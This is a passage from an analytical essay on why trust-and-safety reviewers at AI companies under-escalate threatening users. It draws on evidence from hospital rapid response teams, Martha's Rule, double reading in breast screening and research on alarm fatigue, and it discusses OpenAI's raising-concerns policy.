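When a reviewer escalates less often, she may have changed her mind about the users or about her managers. A company could help distinguish these by having reviewers record how likely they think harm is before they make a recommendation. If her estimates stay the same while her escalations fall, she has changed her mind about her managers. This wouldn't catch every case. Morrison and Milliken point out that people find it uncomfortable to act against what they believe. She could relieve the discomfort by deciding that the messages really were fiction, and then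 her estimates would fall too.

Refusals don't discourage everyone. HCAMag, a trade publication, describes a study of 1,800 ideas that employees put in online suggestion boxes over 12 years. People whose first ideas the company rejected kept submitting more, and tended to give up only after about 27. But people who use a suggestion box choose to, so they may be unusually persistent. A reviewer who escalates ten cases a month would also reach 27 in her third month.

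### Accuracy scores, quotas and contractors

Reviewers can learn the same lesson faster from how the company measures them. Suppose it compares a sample of each reviewer's decisions with an auditor's and counts every disagreement as one error. A needless escalation then lowers a reviewer's score as much as a missed one. The threshold formula gives 1/(1 + 1), so she does best by escalating only when she thinks the auditor is more than 50 percent likely to escalate. The company's written policy might imply a threshold of 1 percent, but her bonus or her job depends on her score. Counting each missed escalation as many errors instead of one would bring the scoring closer to the policy.

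Quotas also discourage escalation. A reviewer who must review 100 conversations in eight hours has less than five minutes for each. If an escalation requires a 20-minute write-up, it takes as long as reviewing four more conversations. She can save time by dismissing long, ambiguous conversations, which most need careful reading.

Many internet companies also hire contractors for content review, which puts another firm between the reviewer and the people who decide. That firm wants to keep its client and has little reason to tell the client that its criteria are wrong. A reviewer also has to keep users' messages private, so she can't ask a friend, or a psychologist she knows, whether her alarm is reasonable. She can ask only her colleagues, who are judged by the same score.

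All this is inferred from the incentives. Nobody has measured it at an AI company, and the companies publish almost nothing about how they score, time or pay the people who read flagged conversations. There is better evidence on exhaustion, which seems a likely result of reading violent messages all day. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* pooled 84 studies of about 35,000 people and found that those with more burnout tended to withhold more or speak up less, a moderate correlation (0.36). The correlation doesn't show whether burnout makes people keep worries to themselves or whether keeping worries to themselves burns them out.

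### How a manager says no

Managers who receive mostly false alarms have to turn most of them down, so how they do it matters. *How bosses react influences whether workers speak up* (2019) describes two studies led by Danielle King, a psychologist at Rice University. She found that when a leader turned down employees' suggestions, they were more willing to offer others if the leader explained the refusal with some sensitivity.

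When a manager turns down an escalation, explaining why helps the reviewer more than being sensitive about it. If he says "this doesn't meet the threshold", she learns only what answer he wants. If he tells her the user posted three chapters of the same screenplay in March, she learns something about recognizing fiction, and she can object if he has his facts wrong. Kindness alone could even do harm, because reviewers might trust the manager and keep escalating while he refuses every case, so their concerns would never lead to action.

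Managers may have the most influence when employees are new. In interviews reported by Maryland Smith (2021), some new employees spoke up more each month as their manager encouraged them, while others, under different supervisors, grew increasingly silent. Feeling powerless also keeps people quiet, according to an experiment and two surveys (one of healthcare workers) described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. A manager could reduce that feeling by letting reviewers make some decisions themselves, such as sending a case to a specialist without asking permission.

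Many hospitals train staff to speak up, and a similar course could let nervous reviewers practice disagreeing. It would help reviewers who are afraid to object more than those who think objecting is futile, because it doesn't change how managers respond to objections. To test whether the course worked, a manager could wrongly dismiss a planted case some months later and see who objects. A questionnaire at the end of the course wouldn't show this, because people can leave a workshop confident and still not speak up at work.

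### What protected channels cover

An employee whose manager won't listen may be able to raise the concern with someone else. In June 2025, when OpenAI decided not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account, it had a three-page policy on raising concerns. It replaced that policy with a 13-page version on January 12, 2026, four weeks before the shooting. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, calls the new version the most comprehensive from any leading AI company.

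The policy treats "AI safety concerns" as a separate category from misconduct. The category covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society, and its examples include "insufficient mitigations for known misuse". A reviewer could reasonably argue that this includes a case where the company banned a dangerous user but did nothing more, although the policy doesn't mention disputes over individual users.

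She might not get far. The compliance team asks whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. It can take the concern to senior leadership or a board committee, but it can also conclude that the decision already had "appropriate stakeholder involvement". In the Tumbler Ridge case, senior managers and lawyers had discussed the account with the people who were worried about it. On paper, it looks as though the right people were involved, even if they decided wrongly.

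The process may also be too slow. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but its policy sets no deadline for safety concerns. That pace is tolerable for a dispute about how to test a model, but too slow to help if the user plans to act at the weekend. Under the policy, contractors who suspect misconduct should go to their own employer first, unless OpenAI employees are involved or it is an emergency.

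OpenAI also says that staff are always free to report concerns to outside authorities, including law enforcement, and that it won't retaliate against those who do so in good faith. But under the same policy, disclosing confidential information without authorization and mishandling user data are misconduct. A reviewer who called the police about a user after her manager had refused to could not be sure which rule the company would apply.

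AIWI found that the new policy significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. The policy still lacks a way to appeal, a guarantee that the compliance team is independent of executives, and wording to make the ban on retaliation legally enforceable. Other companies had published less. When AIWI wrote in January 2026, Anthropic had released a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for its most capable models, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had released none. A reviewer's disagreement about one threatening user would not obviously count as such a breach.

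AIWI warns that internal reporting can be risky, and cites research in which people who reported internally made up over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that reporting externally is safer. If 95 percent of whistleblowers reported internally, they could account for most retaliation cases even if those who reported externally faced retaliation at a higher rate.

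Anonymity is meant to remove the risk, and OpenAI says it cannot trace reports made through its anonymous line. That should protect someone who complains about something hundreds of employees know. But if only a dozen people have discussed an account and two of them wanted to call the police, the manager who refused can guess who complained even if the report is untraceable.

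## Calling for help on hospital wards

A nurse who is worried about a patient can handle it herself, tell somebody senior, or wait and see, and a reviewer who is worried about a user has much the same choice. Hospitals have studied the nurse's choice since the 1990s, and they usually find out within days whether waiting was a mistake.

Patients on ordinary wards usually show warning signs before they collapse. In the hours before a cardiac arrest, many breathe faster, have falling blood pressure or become confused, and often a nurse has written the abnormal readings on the chart. The failure comes at the next step, when someone has to decide whether the readings justify calling for help.

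### Teams, calling criteria and scores

A rapid response team, which Australian hospitals call a medical emergency team, brings intensive care staff to a ward before the patient's heart stops. Any nurse can call it directly. Under the older arrangement, the nurse called a junior doctor, who might call a more senior one, and each of them could decide to wait.

Written calling criteria tell staff when to call for help. A typical Australian list from the early 2000s included a pulse below 40 or above 140, a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) below 90, more than 36 breaths a minute and a sudden loss of alertness. It also let staff call if they were seriously worried for any other reason.

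Criteria like these can miss a patient who is slightly abnormal in every respect. An early warning score catches her by adding up small deviations. British hospitals use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. It gives up to three points for each of six measurements, and two more if the patient needs extra oxygen. Here is an invented patient two days after bowel surgery:

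| Measurement | 10 a.m. | Points | Noon | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 25 | 3 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 93% | 2 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 | 98 | 2 |
| Pulse | 104 | 1 | 115 | 2 |
| Alertness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.3 °C | 1 | 38.6 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** | | **10** |

At 10 a.m. no single reading looks alarming, but a total score of five or six calls for an urgent assessment and new readings at least every hour. A score of three on any one measurement does too, though a patient with nothing else wrong may only need a ward doctor. A total of seven or more calls for an emergency assessment by people with critical care skills. By noon the patient's total is well above seven, but she still doesn't meet any of the numerical criteria on the Australian list.

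### The MERIT trial

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports MERIT, the first large randomized test of these teams. The investigators randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to continue as before. The hospitals with teams spent four months teaching staff the criteria, which they printed on posters and attached to every ID badge. Over the next six months, the investigators counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

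Staff in the hospitals with medical emergency teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the rate of bad outcomes was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with a team and 5.86 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Staff had called the team for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care. *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) suggests that staff missed many chances to intervene early.

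A team can help only the patients it sees. Suppose it prevents 30 percent of bad outcomes among the patients it reaches in time, but staff call it for only 30 percent of the patients who need it. It then prevents 30 percent of 30 percent, or 9 percent of the total. In MERIT, the rate of bad outcomes was about 9 percent lower in the hospitals with teams. Staff may have seldom called an effective team, but hospitals differed so much from one another that the result is equally consistent with the teams having no effect.

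The trial had little chance of distinguishing between these. Its planners had expected 18 hospitals to be enough to detect a 30 percent reduction, but bad outcomes were rarer and hospitals more varied than they had assumed. The investigators later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals. Because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, detecting a 9 percent reduction would have required about eleven times as many, or more than a thousand.

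The 30 percent figure could also be too low or too high. It leaves out patients whom the team kept out of intensive care by treating them on the ward, which makes staff look worse at calling than they were. But it includes patients whom the team itself sent to intensive care, which makes staff look better than they were. The published figure doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Evidence since MERIT

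Some hospitals call their teams much more often. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports lower long-term mortality among surgical patients at one Australian hospital after it introduced a team. The paper puts the rate there at 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, 5.6 times the rate in MERIT, and suggests that the hospital's twelve months of preparation may explain the gap. Part of the gap must also come from comparing patients who had just had major surgery with everyone admitted to a hospital.

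Most other studies compare a hospital before and after it introduced a team. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* describes one in which unexpected deaths fell from 3.77 to 2.05 per 1,000 admissions, and others that found no benefit, or even found harm. MERIT is a reason to distrust the good results, because cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the trial in the two groups of hospitals combined. A study without a comparison group could have credited the team with an improvement that had other causes.

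A non-randomized French study compared four hospitals in Montpellier, one of which introduced a team. Unexpected deaths fell from 21.9 to 17.4 per 1,000 admissions at that hospital and did not change significantly at the other three, according to the abstract in *French Intensive Care Society, International congress* (2016).

Reviews of the evidence reached different conclusions depending on which studies they included. The Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes strict medical reviews, included only two randomized trials and found the evidence inconclusive, according to *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome*. One was MERIT, and the other, in which nurses ran the service around the clock, did find fewer deaths. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon's *Rapid response systems* (2015) included 29 studies, most of them not randomized, and found about a third fewer cardiac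 arrests among adults and 13 percent fewer deaths in hospital.

The reduction in cardiac arrests is probably real, but some of it may not reflect deaths prevented. A team that recognizes that a patient is dying may agree with her not to attempt resuscitation, and many studies then don't count her death as a cardiac arrest.

### Why nurses wait

Hospital staff can fail to call for help even when they know a patient is ill. Shearer, Marshall and colleagues studied four hospitals in one Australian health service for *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?* (2012). Of the patients whose readings met the criteria for calling, 42 percent had not received the proper response. In about seven cases in ten, the staff knew that the patient met the criteria, and about three-quarters of the staff were quite or very worried. The researchers interviewed 91 of the staff, who gave mostly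 social reasons for not calling. They were following unwritten local customs about whom to call and when.

One such custom is to call the patient's own doctor first. *Nurses' attitudes to a medical emergency team service in a teaching hospital* (Jones, Baldwin and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of 351 nurses at a hospital with an established medical emergency team. Nearly all of them valued the team, but 72 percent would call the covering doctor before calling it. About 10 percent held back because someone might say the patient wasn't ill enough, and 2 percent because someone might criticize their care.

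If the nurses answered honestly, routine keeps more of them from calling than fear does. But the two are hard to separate. If a doctor once rebuked a nurse for going over his head, she may call him first for the rest of her career and come to see this as good manners rather than fear.

Nurses also wait because they want to be sure. Taking the patient's pulse again in half an hour is sensible the first time, but if the patient gets slightly worse at every reading, there is never an obvious moment to call. Calling also takes time, because the nurse has to stay with the team and explain the case while her other patients wait. This makes it hardest to call on busy nights, when she is also most likely to have missed something.

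### Discretion or a trigger rule

A hospital can let the nurse decide whether to call for help. She has seen the patient all day and may notice that he has stopped joking or has gone gray, which no score records. But any reason for waiting can then influence her decision.

A trigger rule takes the decision away from the nurse by requiring her to call a doctor when a patient's score reaches seven. This protects her as well as the patient. If the doctor asks why she woke him at three in the morning, she can cite the score, and he can direct any complaint to whoever wrote the rule. The rule also means she has to justify not calling, rather than calling.

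There is some evidence that firmer criteria produce more calls. In *Use of medical emergency team responses to reduce hospital cardiopulmonary arrests* (2004), DeVita, Braithwaite and colleagues describe a Pittsburgh hospital that introduced objective criteria for calling the team. Calls rose from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 admissions, and cardiac arrests fell from 6.5 to 5.4. This is another before-and-after comparison, so the rise in calls is more convincing than the fall in arrests.

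MERIT shows that the criteria may do little without enforcement. Staff in the study wore the criteria around their necks. After the teaching period, the investigators left each hospital to maintain the system and did not check how well it did. A rule becomes mandatory in practice only if someone checks the charts for patients nobody called about and asks why. Hospitals can do this because the readings stay in the record.

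### Martha's Rule

Both of these designs depend on ward staff to act. A third lets other people call for help without going through the team in charge of the patient.

England introduced Martha's Rule after the death of Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who injured her pancreas when she fell off her bike in 2021. She developed sepsis at King's College Hospital in London, where staff did not respond when her family told them she was getting worse. A coroner later ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents, Merope Mills and Paul Laity, campaigned for a right to a second opinion, and the Patient Safety Commissioner (2023) sent the health secretary recommendations for the rule.

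NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) describes the rule's three parts. Staff must ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Patients and families can phone for an urgent review if they think nobody is responding to a decline. Staff can also ask a different team for a review if they believe their own is not doing enough. In most hospitals, that team consists of critical care nurses and doctors who examine the patient themselves, so they don't have to rely on somebody else's summary as the FBI supervisor in the Parkland case did.

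The scheme began at 143 hospital sites in spring 2024 and has since spread to more than 200. By the end of July 2026 people had made more than 19,000 calls, including a record 1,678 that month, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). Emergency departments are due to join by March 2028. The latest detailed results, in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), cover the first 19 months:

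| Who called | Calls | Patient was acutely deteriorating |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about patients who were acutely deteriorating, 1,930 led to a change in treatment on the ward, such as new tests, fluids or antibiotics. Another 574 led to what NHS England classes as transfers of care, including 203 referrals to specialists or specialist wards. Only 200 are clearly recorded as moves to intensive or high-dependency care, or about one in every 67 calls of all kinds. In the other 1,832, the reviewers gave advice but made no changes.

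Some of the calls about other matters were still useful. More than 3,000 were about a clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a medication problem, and a similar number were about poor communication or plans for going home.

The staff calls are the most interesting for designing a review team. These callers had clinical training and colleagues to talk to, yet they used a route around their own team nearly 2,000 times. In three out of five calls, they were right that a patient was deteriorating. Martha's parents see the staff calls as evidence that hierarchy and "some doctors' resistance to being challenged" affect care every day. Staff might also call because the ward doctor is busy with another emergency. That is a different problem, but the same route around the team addresses it.

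Direct access helps only people who know about it. In a survey of 2,047 members of the public in September 2025, 32 percent had heard of Martha's Rule, and those with a higher education were four times as likely to have heard of it. Patients with dementia, those who speak little English and those with no visitors are among the least likely to benefit.

### What the call figures cannot show

A 2025 BBC story, *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England*, ran under a headline about hundreds of lives saved. The headline was based on 241 "potentially life-saving interventions", in which staff moved or treated a patient after a call. Some of these patients would have died without the call, some would have gone to intensive care two hours later when a doctor came round, and some would have recovered where they were. To count each group, researchers would need to know what happens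 to similar patients when nobody calls.

A rise in calls is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that more families know the number, that more hospitals have joined or that wards have become worse at listening. The figures leave out patients who were deteriorating but for whom nobody phoned. NIHR's *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation* describes a three-year study that will compare deaths and intensive care admissions across 221 sites. Its list of unanswered questions includes whether the rule reduces deterioration.

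NHS England found that in 81 percent of the Martha's Rule deterioration calls with an early warning score on record, the score had been too low to trigger escalation. More than two-thirds of those patients then had a transfer or a change in treatment. When a score is high, ward staff usually respond and nobody has a reason to use Martha's Rule, so the calls mostly concern patients whom the score has already failed to pick out. The figures therefore don't show that early warning scores miss four in five deteriorating patients.

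Still, 1,248 patients with reassuring scores got a transfer or a new treatment after somebody insisted that they looked wrong, and a trigger rule alone would have missed them. In another 439 cases, somebody phoned even though the score was high enough to trigger escalation. Some of those wards may have been escalating slowly rather than not at all, but the trigger rule had evidently not been enough for these callers. A hospital that uses a score also needs the phone line, and a hospital that has only the phone line probably needs a score.

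### When there are too many alarms

A hospital could lower the threshold for calling for help to reduce dangerous delays, but the main drawback is alarm fatigue. People who hear many false alarms become slower to respond to all alarms, including real ones.

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five American intensive care units, with 77 beds in total, for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). Most of the more than 2.5 million alarms were silent messages on a screen, but each bed still averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled an abnormal heart rhythm and found that 89 percent were false.

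*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) used video to measure how quickly nurses responded to alarms. On the ordinary ward, 99 percent of the alarms about a patient's condition needed no action. The more of these a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next alarm. This doesn't prove that the earlier alarms caused the delay, since a nurse with many alarms may just be busier.

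A lower trigger can help fewer patients than a higher one if staff act on a smaller share of its alarms. The average number helped is the number of deteriorating patients the trigger identifies multiplied by the share of alarms that staff act on. Suppose eight patients in a hospital are deteriorating on a given day. A high trigger produces 20 alarms and identifies five of the eight patients. If staff act on 95 percent of the alarms, they help 4.75 patients on average. A low trigger identifies seven patients but produces 80 alarms. If staff act on only 60 percent of those, they help 4.2. To help more patients than they did with the high trigger, they would have to act on at least 68 percent of four times as many alarms.

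That assumes they ignore real and false alarms equally, which is too pessimistic if experienced nurses can tell some of them apart. It also leaves out intensive care patients, whose doctors and nurses are away answering calls.

Martha's Rule has not come near this point. In March 2026 hospitals received between five and six calls per site. The seven trusts that tried it in their emergency departments received 69 calls in about six months and needed no additional clinical staff. Calls have stayed rare so far because a person has to be worried enough to make one.

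### From blood pressure to intent

A review team could add up points for warning signs, as NEWS2 does. A user might have a grievance, have recently lost his job, mention a gun in the house and ask when a building empties. Each sign may be too weak to justify escalation on its own, but the combined points would bring him to a specialist's attention, much as four mildly abnormal readings bring a doctor to a patient's bed.

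The points would be much less trustworthy than those in an early warning score, though. Two nurses measuring a patient's blood pressure should get the same number, but two reviewers may disagree about whether a message shows a grievance or just a bad mood. Researchers could also test early warning scores on large numbers of patients whose outcomes they knew within a day or so. A company may have only a handful of confirmed attackers to learn from, so its weights would be educated guesses. They might still be better than each reviewer's private guesses, because everyone would use the same weights and people could challenge them.

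A patient can't lower his pulse to avoid triggering a call for help, but a chat user who knows that naming a target will alert someone can leave the name out. A nurse can also check the patient again in an hour, while a reviewer has nothing new to check unless the user writes again.

These weaknesses matter less if the trigger alerts a specialist inside the company rather than the police. If a doctor responds to a score of seven and the patient turns out to be fine, the patient loses a little sleep. Sending police to someone's door on equally weak evidence would do far more harm. It could also give the police alarm fatigue, since only five of about 232 referrals in the earlier example with a lower threshold concerned a real threat.

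A trigger that requires a call to the police should therefore rest on signs in the text that two reviewers would nearly always agree on, such as a named victim and a stated date. An auditor could check compliance the way a hospital checks its charts, by searching for conversations that contain both signs but led to no call, and asking why. The Florida analyst who described shooting his former girlfriend would have met a rule like this, but going by OpenAI's account, the Tumbler Ridge user would not have.

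For a user like that one, the staff route in Martha's Rule is a better model. Trust and safety has no equivalent of the patient's family, but a reviewer whose manager has dismissed a case could have the right to send it to a different team, which would read the messages itself and answer within hours. The company would have to choose carefully who sits on that team and whether it can overrule the manager. If the team reports to him or can only offer advice, he can still dismiss the case.

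## Second review in breast screening, medication checks and content moderation

Under Martha's Rule, a second team examines a patient only if somebody asks. An organization can also make second review routine, so that another person examines every case of a certain kind. Breast screening programs do this with X-rays, hospitals with drugs, and Meta with posts by famous people. Some of these reviews find cases that the first person missed, while others mainly stop the first person from acting. A company that wants to miss fewer threats could easily set up the second kind by mistake.

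### Two reviewers who disagree

In the earlier example, a reviewer catches 70 percent of the ten real threats among 10,000 flagged accounts and wrongly refers 2 percent of the harmless accounts. Suppose a second, equally accurate reviewer reads all 10,000 without knowing the first reviewer's decisions.

Under an either-may-escalate rule, either reviewer can escalate a case alone. The pair misses a threat only when both reviewers miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time, so they catch 91 percent of threats. They clear a harmless user only when both reviewers do so, which happens about 96 percent of the time (0.98 × 0.98), so they wrongly refer about 396 people.

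If both reviewers must agree before referring a user, they catch only the threats that both spot, which is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent. They wrongly refer a harmless user only if both make the same mistake about him, which happens to about four people.

A company can also ask a third reviewer to settle the disagreements, which screening programs call arbitration. The last row assumes that this person is as good as the other two:

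| Rule | Real threats caught, out of 10 | Harmless users referred |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 7 | about 200 |
| Either may escalate | 9.1 | about 396 |
| Both must agree | 4.9 | about 4 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 7.8 | about 12 |

Letting either reviewer escalate catches 2.1 more threats than using one reviewer and produces 196 more false referrals, or about 93 for each extra threat. Requiring both to agree misses 2.1 more threats than using one reviewer and avoids 196 false referrals, which is the same ratio. The company should therefore let either reviewer escalate if a miss is more than 93 times as bad as a false referral, and require agreement if it is less. Leaving salaries aside, a single reviewer is never the best of the three options.

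Adding a second reviewer also works better than telling one reviewer to be bolder. The bolder reviewer in the earlier example catches nine threats and makes about 500 false referrals. Two ordinary reviewers catch slightly more threats and make about 100 fewer false referrals.

For referrals to the police, arbitration beats all the other rules if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false referral. The either-may-escalate rule catches 1.3 more threats than arbitration, but with about 300 false referrals for each extra threat. For escalations inside the company, a miss could be thousands of times as bad as a false alarm, and the either-may-escalate rule is clearly the best.

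Letting either reviewer escalate also takes the most staff time. The second reviewer has to read the 9,793 cases that the first dismissed, about 47 times as many as the 207 referrals she would read if both had to agree. A company that is short of staff will be tempted to check only the referrals.

### Four approvals in a row

Each additional approval works like another reviewer under the both-must-agree rule. Suppose a referral needs approval from a senior reviewer, an investigator, a manager and a lawyer, and each approves 80 percent of the serious cases that reach them. Then 41 percent of serious cases get through all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

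Each person in this chain says yes four times out of five, so nobody looks obstructive. The manager sees only his own decisions, so he might reasonably think the company refers most serious cases. For 80 percent of serious cases to reach the police, each of the four would have to approve about 95 percent.

The calculation treats the four decisions as unrelated. If all four reviewers object to exactly the same cases, 80 percent get through, so the true figure probably lies between the calculated one and 80 percent. People with different jobs are likely to object to different cases, though. A lawyer may stop one over privacy, and a manager may stop another because he thinks it is fiction. Variety among reviewers therefore helps cases get through when any reviewer can escalate, but hinders them when any reviewer can refuse.

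### When both reviewers miss the same case

The figures for two reviewers also assume that their mistakes are unrelated. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, describe two extremes. If misses are random, the chance of missing a target twice is the product of the two miss rates. If these searchers cannot find some targets at all, it is the smaller of the two rates. If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of threats, the pair therefore misses between 9 percent and 30 percent, and the upper figure is no better than one reviewer working alone.

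Li and colleagues tested which kind of error people make by asking volunteers to find a T among many Ls and showing them each display twice. When the letters were clear, the misses were almost entirely random, so people who missed a T once were not more likely to miss it again. When the letters were faint and the background noisy, people tended to miss the same ones again. The experiment tested one person twice rather than two people, but a similar distinction probably applies when two reviewers read the same conversation. The second reviewer will often catch a threat that the first overlooked on page 40 of a long chat, but is much less likely to catch one that the first read carefully and took for a screenplay.

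Double reading in breast screening catches far fewer cancers than two independent readers would. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers more than 250,000 Danish mammograms, the first reader caught 63.7 percent of cancers. Two equally good and independent readers would catch 87 percent if either could send a woman for tests. Double reading with arbitration caught 73.9 percent. Part of the shortfall may be due to arbitrators wrongly dismissing cancers. Some of the cancers also appeared up to two years later and may not have been visible on the original images.

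Research on diffusion of responsibility suggests that reviewers might also become less careful when they know a colleague will read the same case. If either reviewer can escalate and their errors are unrelated, two reviewers still catch more than one working alone, unless each one's catch rate falls from 70 percent to below 45 percent.

### Two readers for every mammogram

Many European programs have two specialists read each woman's mammograms, and either reader can propose recalling her for further tests. These programs find cancer in about one in 150 women screened, so readers spend nearly all their time on healthy women. Reviewers of flagged conversations presumably spend nearly all of theirs on harmless ones.

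Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied an either-may-escalate rule in the southern Netherlands in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*. The breast screening program recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. In 99,013 screenings, the first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers added 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. That is about 6.5 false alarms for each additional cancer, compared with fewer than four for each cancer that the first readers found. The second readers were less efficient because the first readers had already picked out most of the obvious cancers.

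When two readers disagree, English centers send the case to a third reader or a small group for arbitration. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76 percent of them, and recalling everyone whom either reader picked would have raised that to 6.19 percent. With arbitration, the rate was 4.08 percent. The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers detected, or about 9 percent. The English program found more cancers than a single reader would have and recalled fewer women, as in the bottom row of the table above.

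A smaller Spanish comparison, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, covered 28,636 women. Double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is 7 percent of the 148 cancers, close to the English figure, so the study was probably just too small to confirm the English result.

The additional cancers also tend to be less dangerous. In England, cancers found only by the second reader were smaller and less likely to have spread to the lymph nodes. Some would never have caused harm, so the women were treated unnecessarily. A second reviewer of conversations may likewise add mostly milder cases, and a company that counts the extra escalations would then overestimate how much violence they prevent.

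Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, examined 487,118 screenings in Norway in which two radiologists scored each woman separately. For 697 of the 3,024 cancers that the program found (23 percent), only one radiologist had flagged the woman. If the program had required both to agree, it would have missed those 697 cancers at screening.

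In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram and discuss any that either of them flags. After such discussions, they dismissed 30,242 women, 117 of whom were found to have cancer before their next screening. These cases made up 13 percent of all interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between screenings. Nearly all the dismissals were right, since fewer than one in 250 of these women had an interval cancer. But their odds of having one were 2.4 times as high as for women whom neither radiologist had flagged.

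One reader's concern is still informative after colleagues overrule it. A review team could therefore mark any account its members disagreed about and send any later flag on the same person straight to a specialist. In the Tumbler Ridge case, such a mark would have helped only if OpenAI had connected the second account to the first.

### Hiding the first verdict

A second reader who knows what the first decided may go along with it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared English centers that hid the first decision with centers that showed it, using data on 1.1 million women. Among women at their first screening whom the first reader had recalled, the second reader also recalled 74.7 percent when the decision was visible and 69.8 percent when it was hidden. This suggests that second readers who could see the first decision copied some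 recalls.

Second readers did not measurably copy dismissals. When the first reader had seen nothing wrong, the second recalled 2.32 percent of women with the first decision visible and 2.33 percent with it hidden. The program caught about 82 percent of cancers either way. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that hiding the first decision will uncover missed threats.

Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch comparison with the opposite result, in a program that recalled every woman the readers disagreed about. The program caught 83.1 percent of cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 75.5 percent when the second reader could. False alarms were also more common when the decision was hidden, at 2.6 percent of women screened compared with 2.2 percent. Neither study assigned readers at random to see or not see the decision, and the English centers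 that hid it may have differed in other ways.

Seeing that a colleague dismissed a case probably influences a conversation reviewer more than a mammogram reader. The English readers saw only that a colleague had not recalled the woman, which is true of about 95 women in 100 and so gave them very little information. A reviewer who opens a case and reads "user is writing a crime novel, see March chats" already has an explanation for everything that follows. Nobody seems to have tested this, but hiding the note until the reviewer has recorded her own opinion takes little effort.

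### AI support in the MASAI trial

Reading every mammogram twice takes a lot of radiologists' time. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could be used to select which mammograms need a second reader. The software scored each examination, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas on the image. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

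*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the main results in January 2026. Among nearly 106,000 women, 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group had an interval cancer, compared with 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that AI support was not appreciably worse. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without, and in both groups 98.5 percent of healthy women avoided a false alarm.

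In the trial's earlier results, summarized in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 percent. Most of the improvement in the share of cancers caught therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer appearing afterwards. Some of the extra cancers found may be harmless.

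The trial is good evidence that second readings do not need to be spread evenly. A company could use software to choose which dismissed conversations most need a second review. But it would have far fewer confirmed cases for training that software than a screening program has, and the software might miss the same kinds of cases as the system that flagged the conversations.

### Why people miss rare things

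Reviewers may also miss threats because threats are so rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for targets in images. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that the volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

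Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that many of these misses were accidental key presses. People who had pressed "no" dozens of times pressed it again before they could stop themselves, and they often corrected the mistake when the researchers let them change their last answer. A review tool could likewise let reviewers undo each dismissal for a minute or two before it takes effect.

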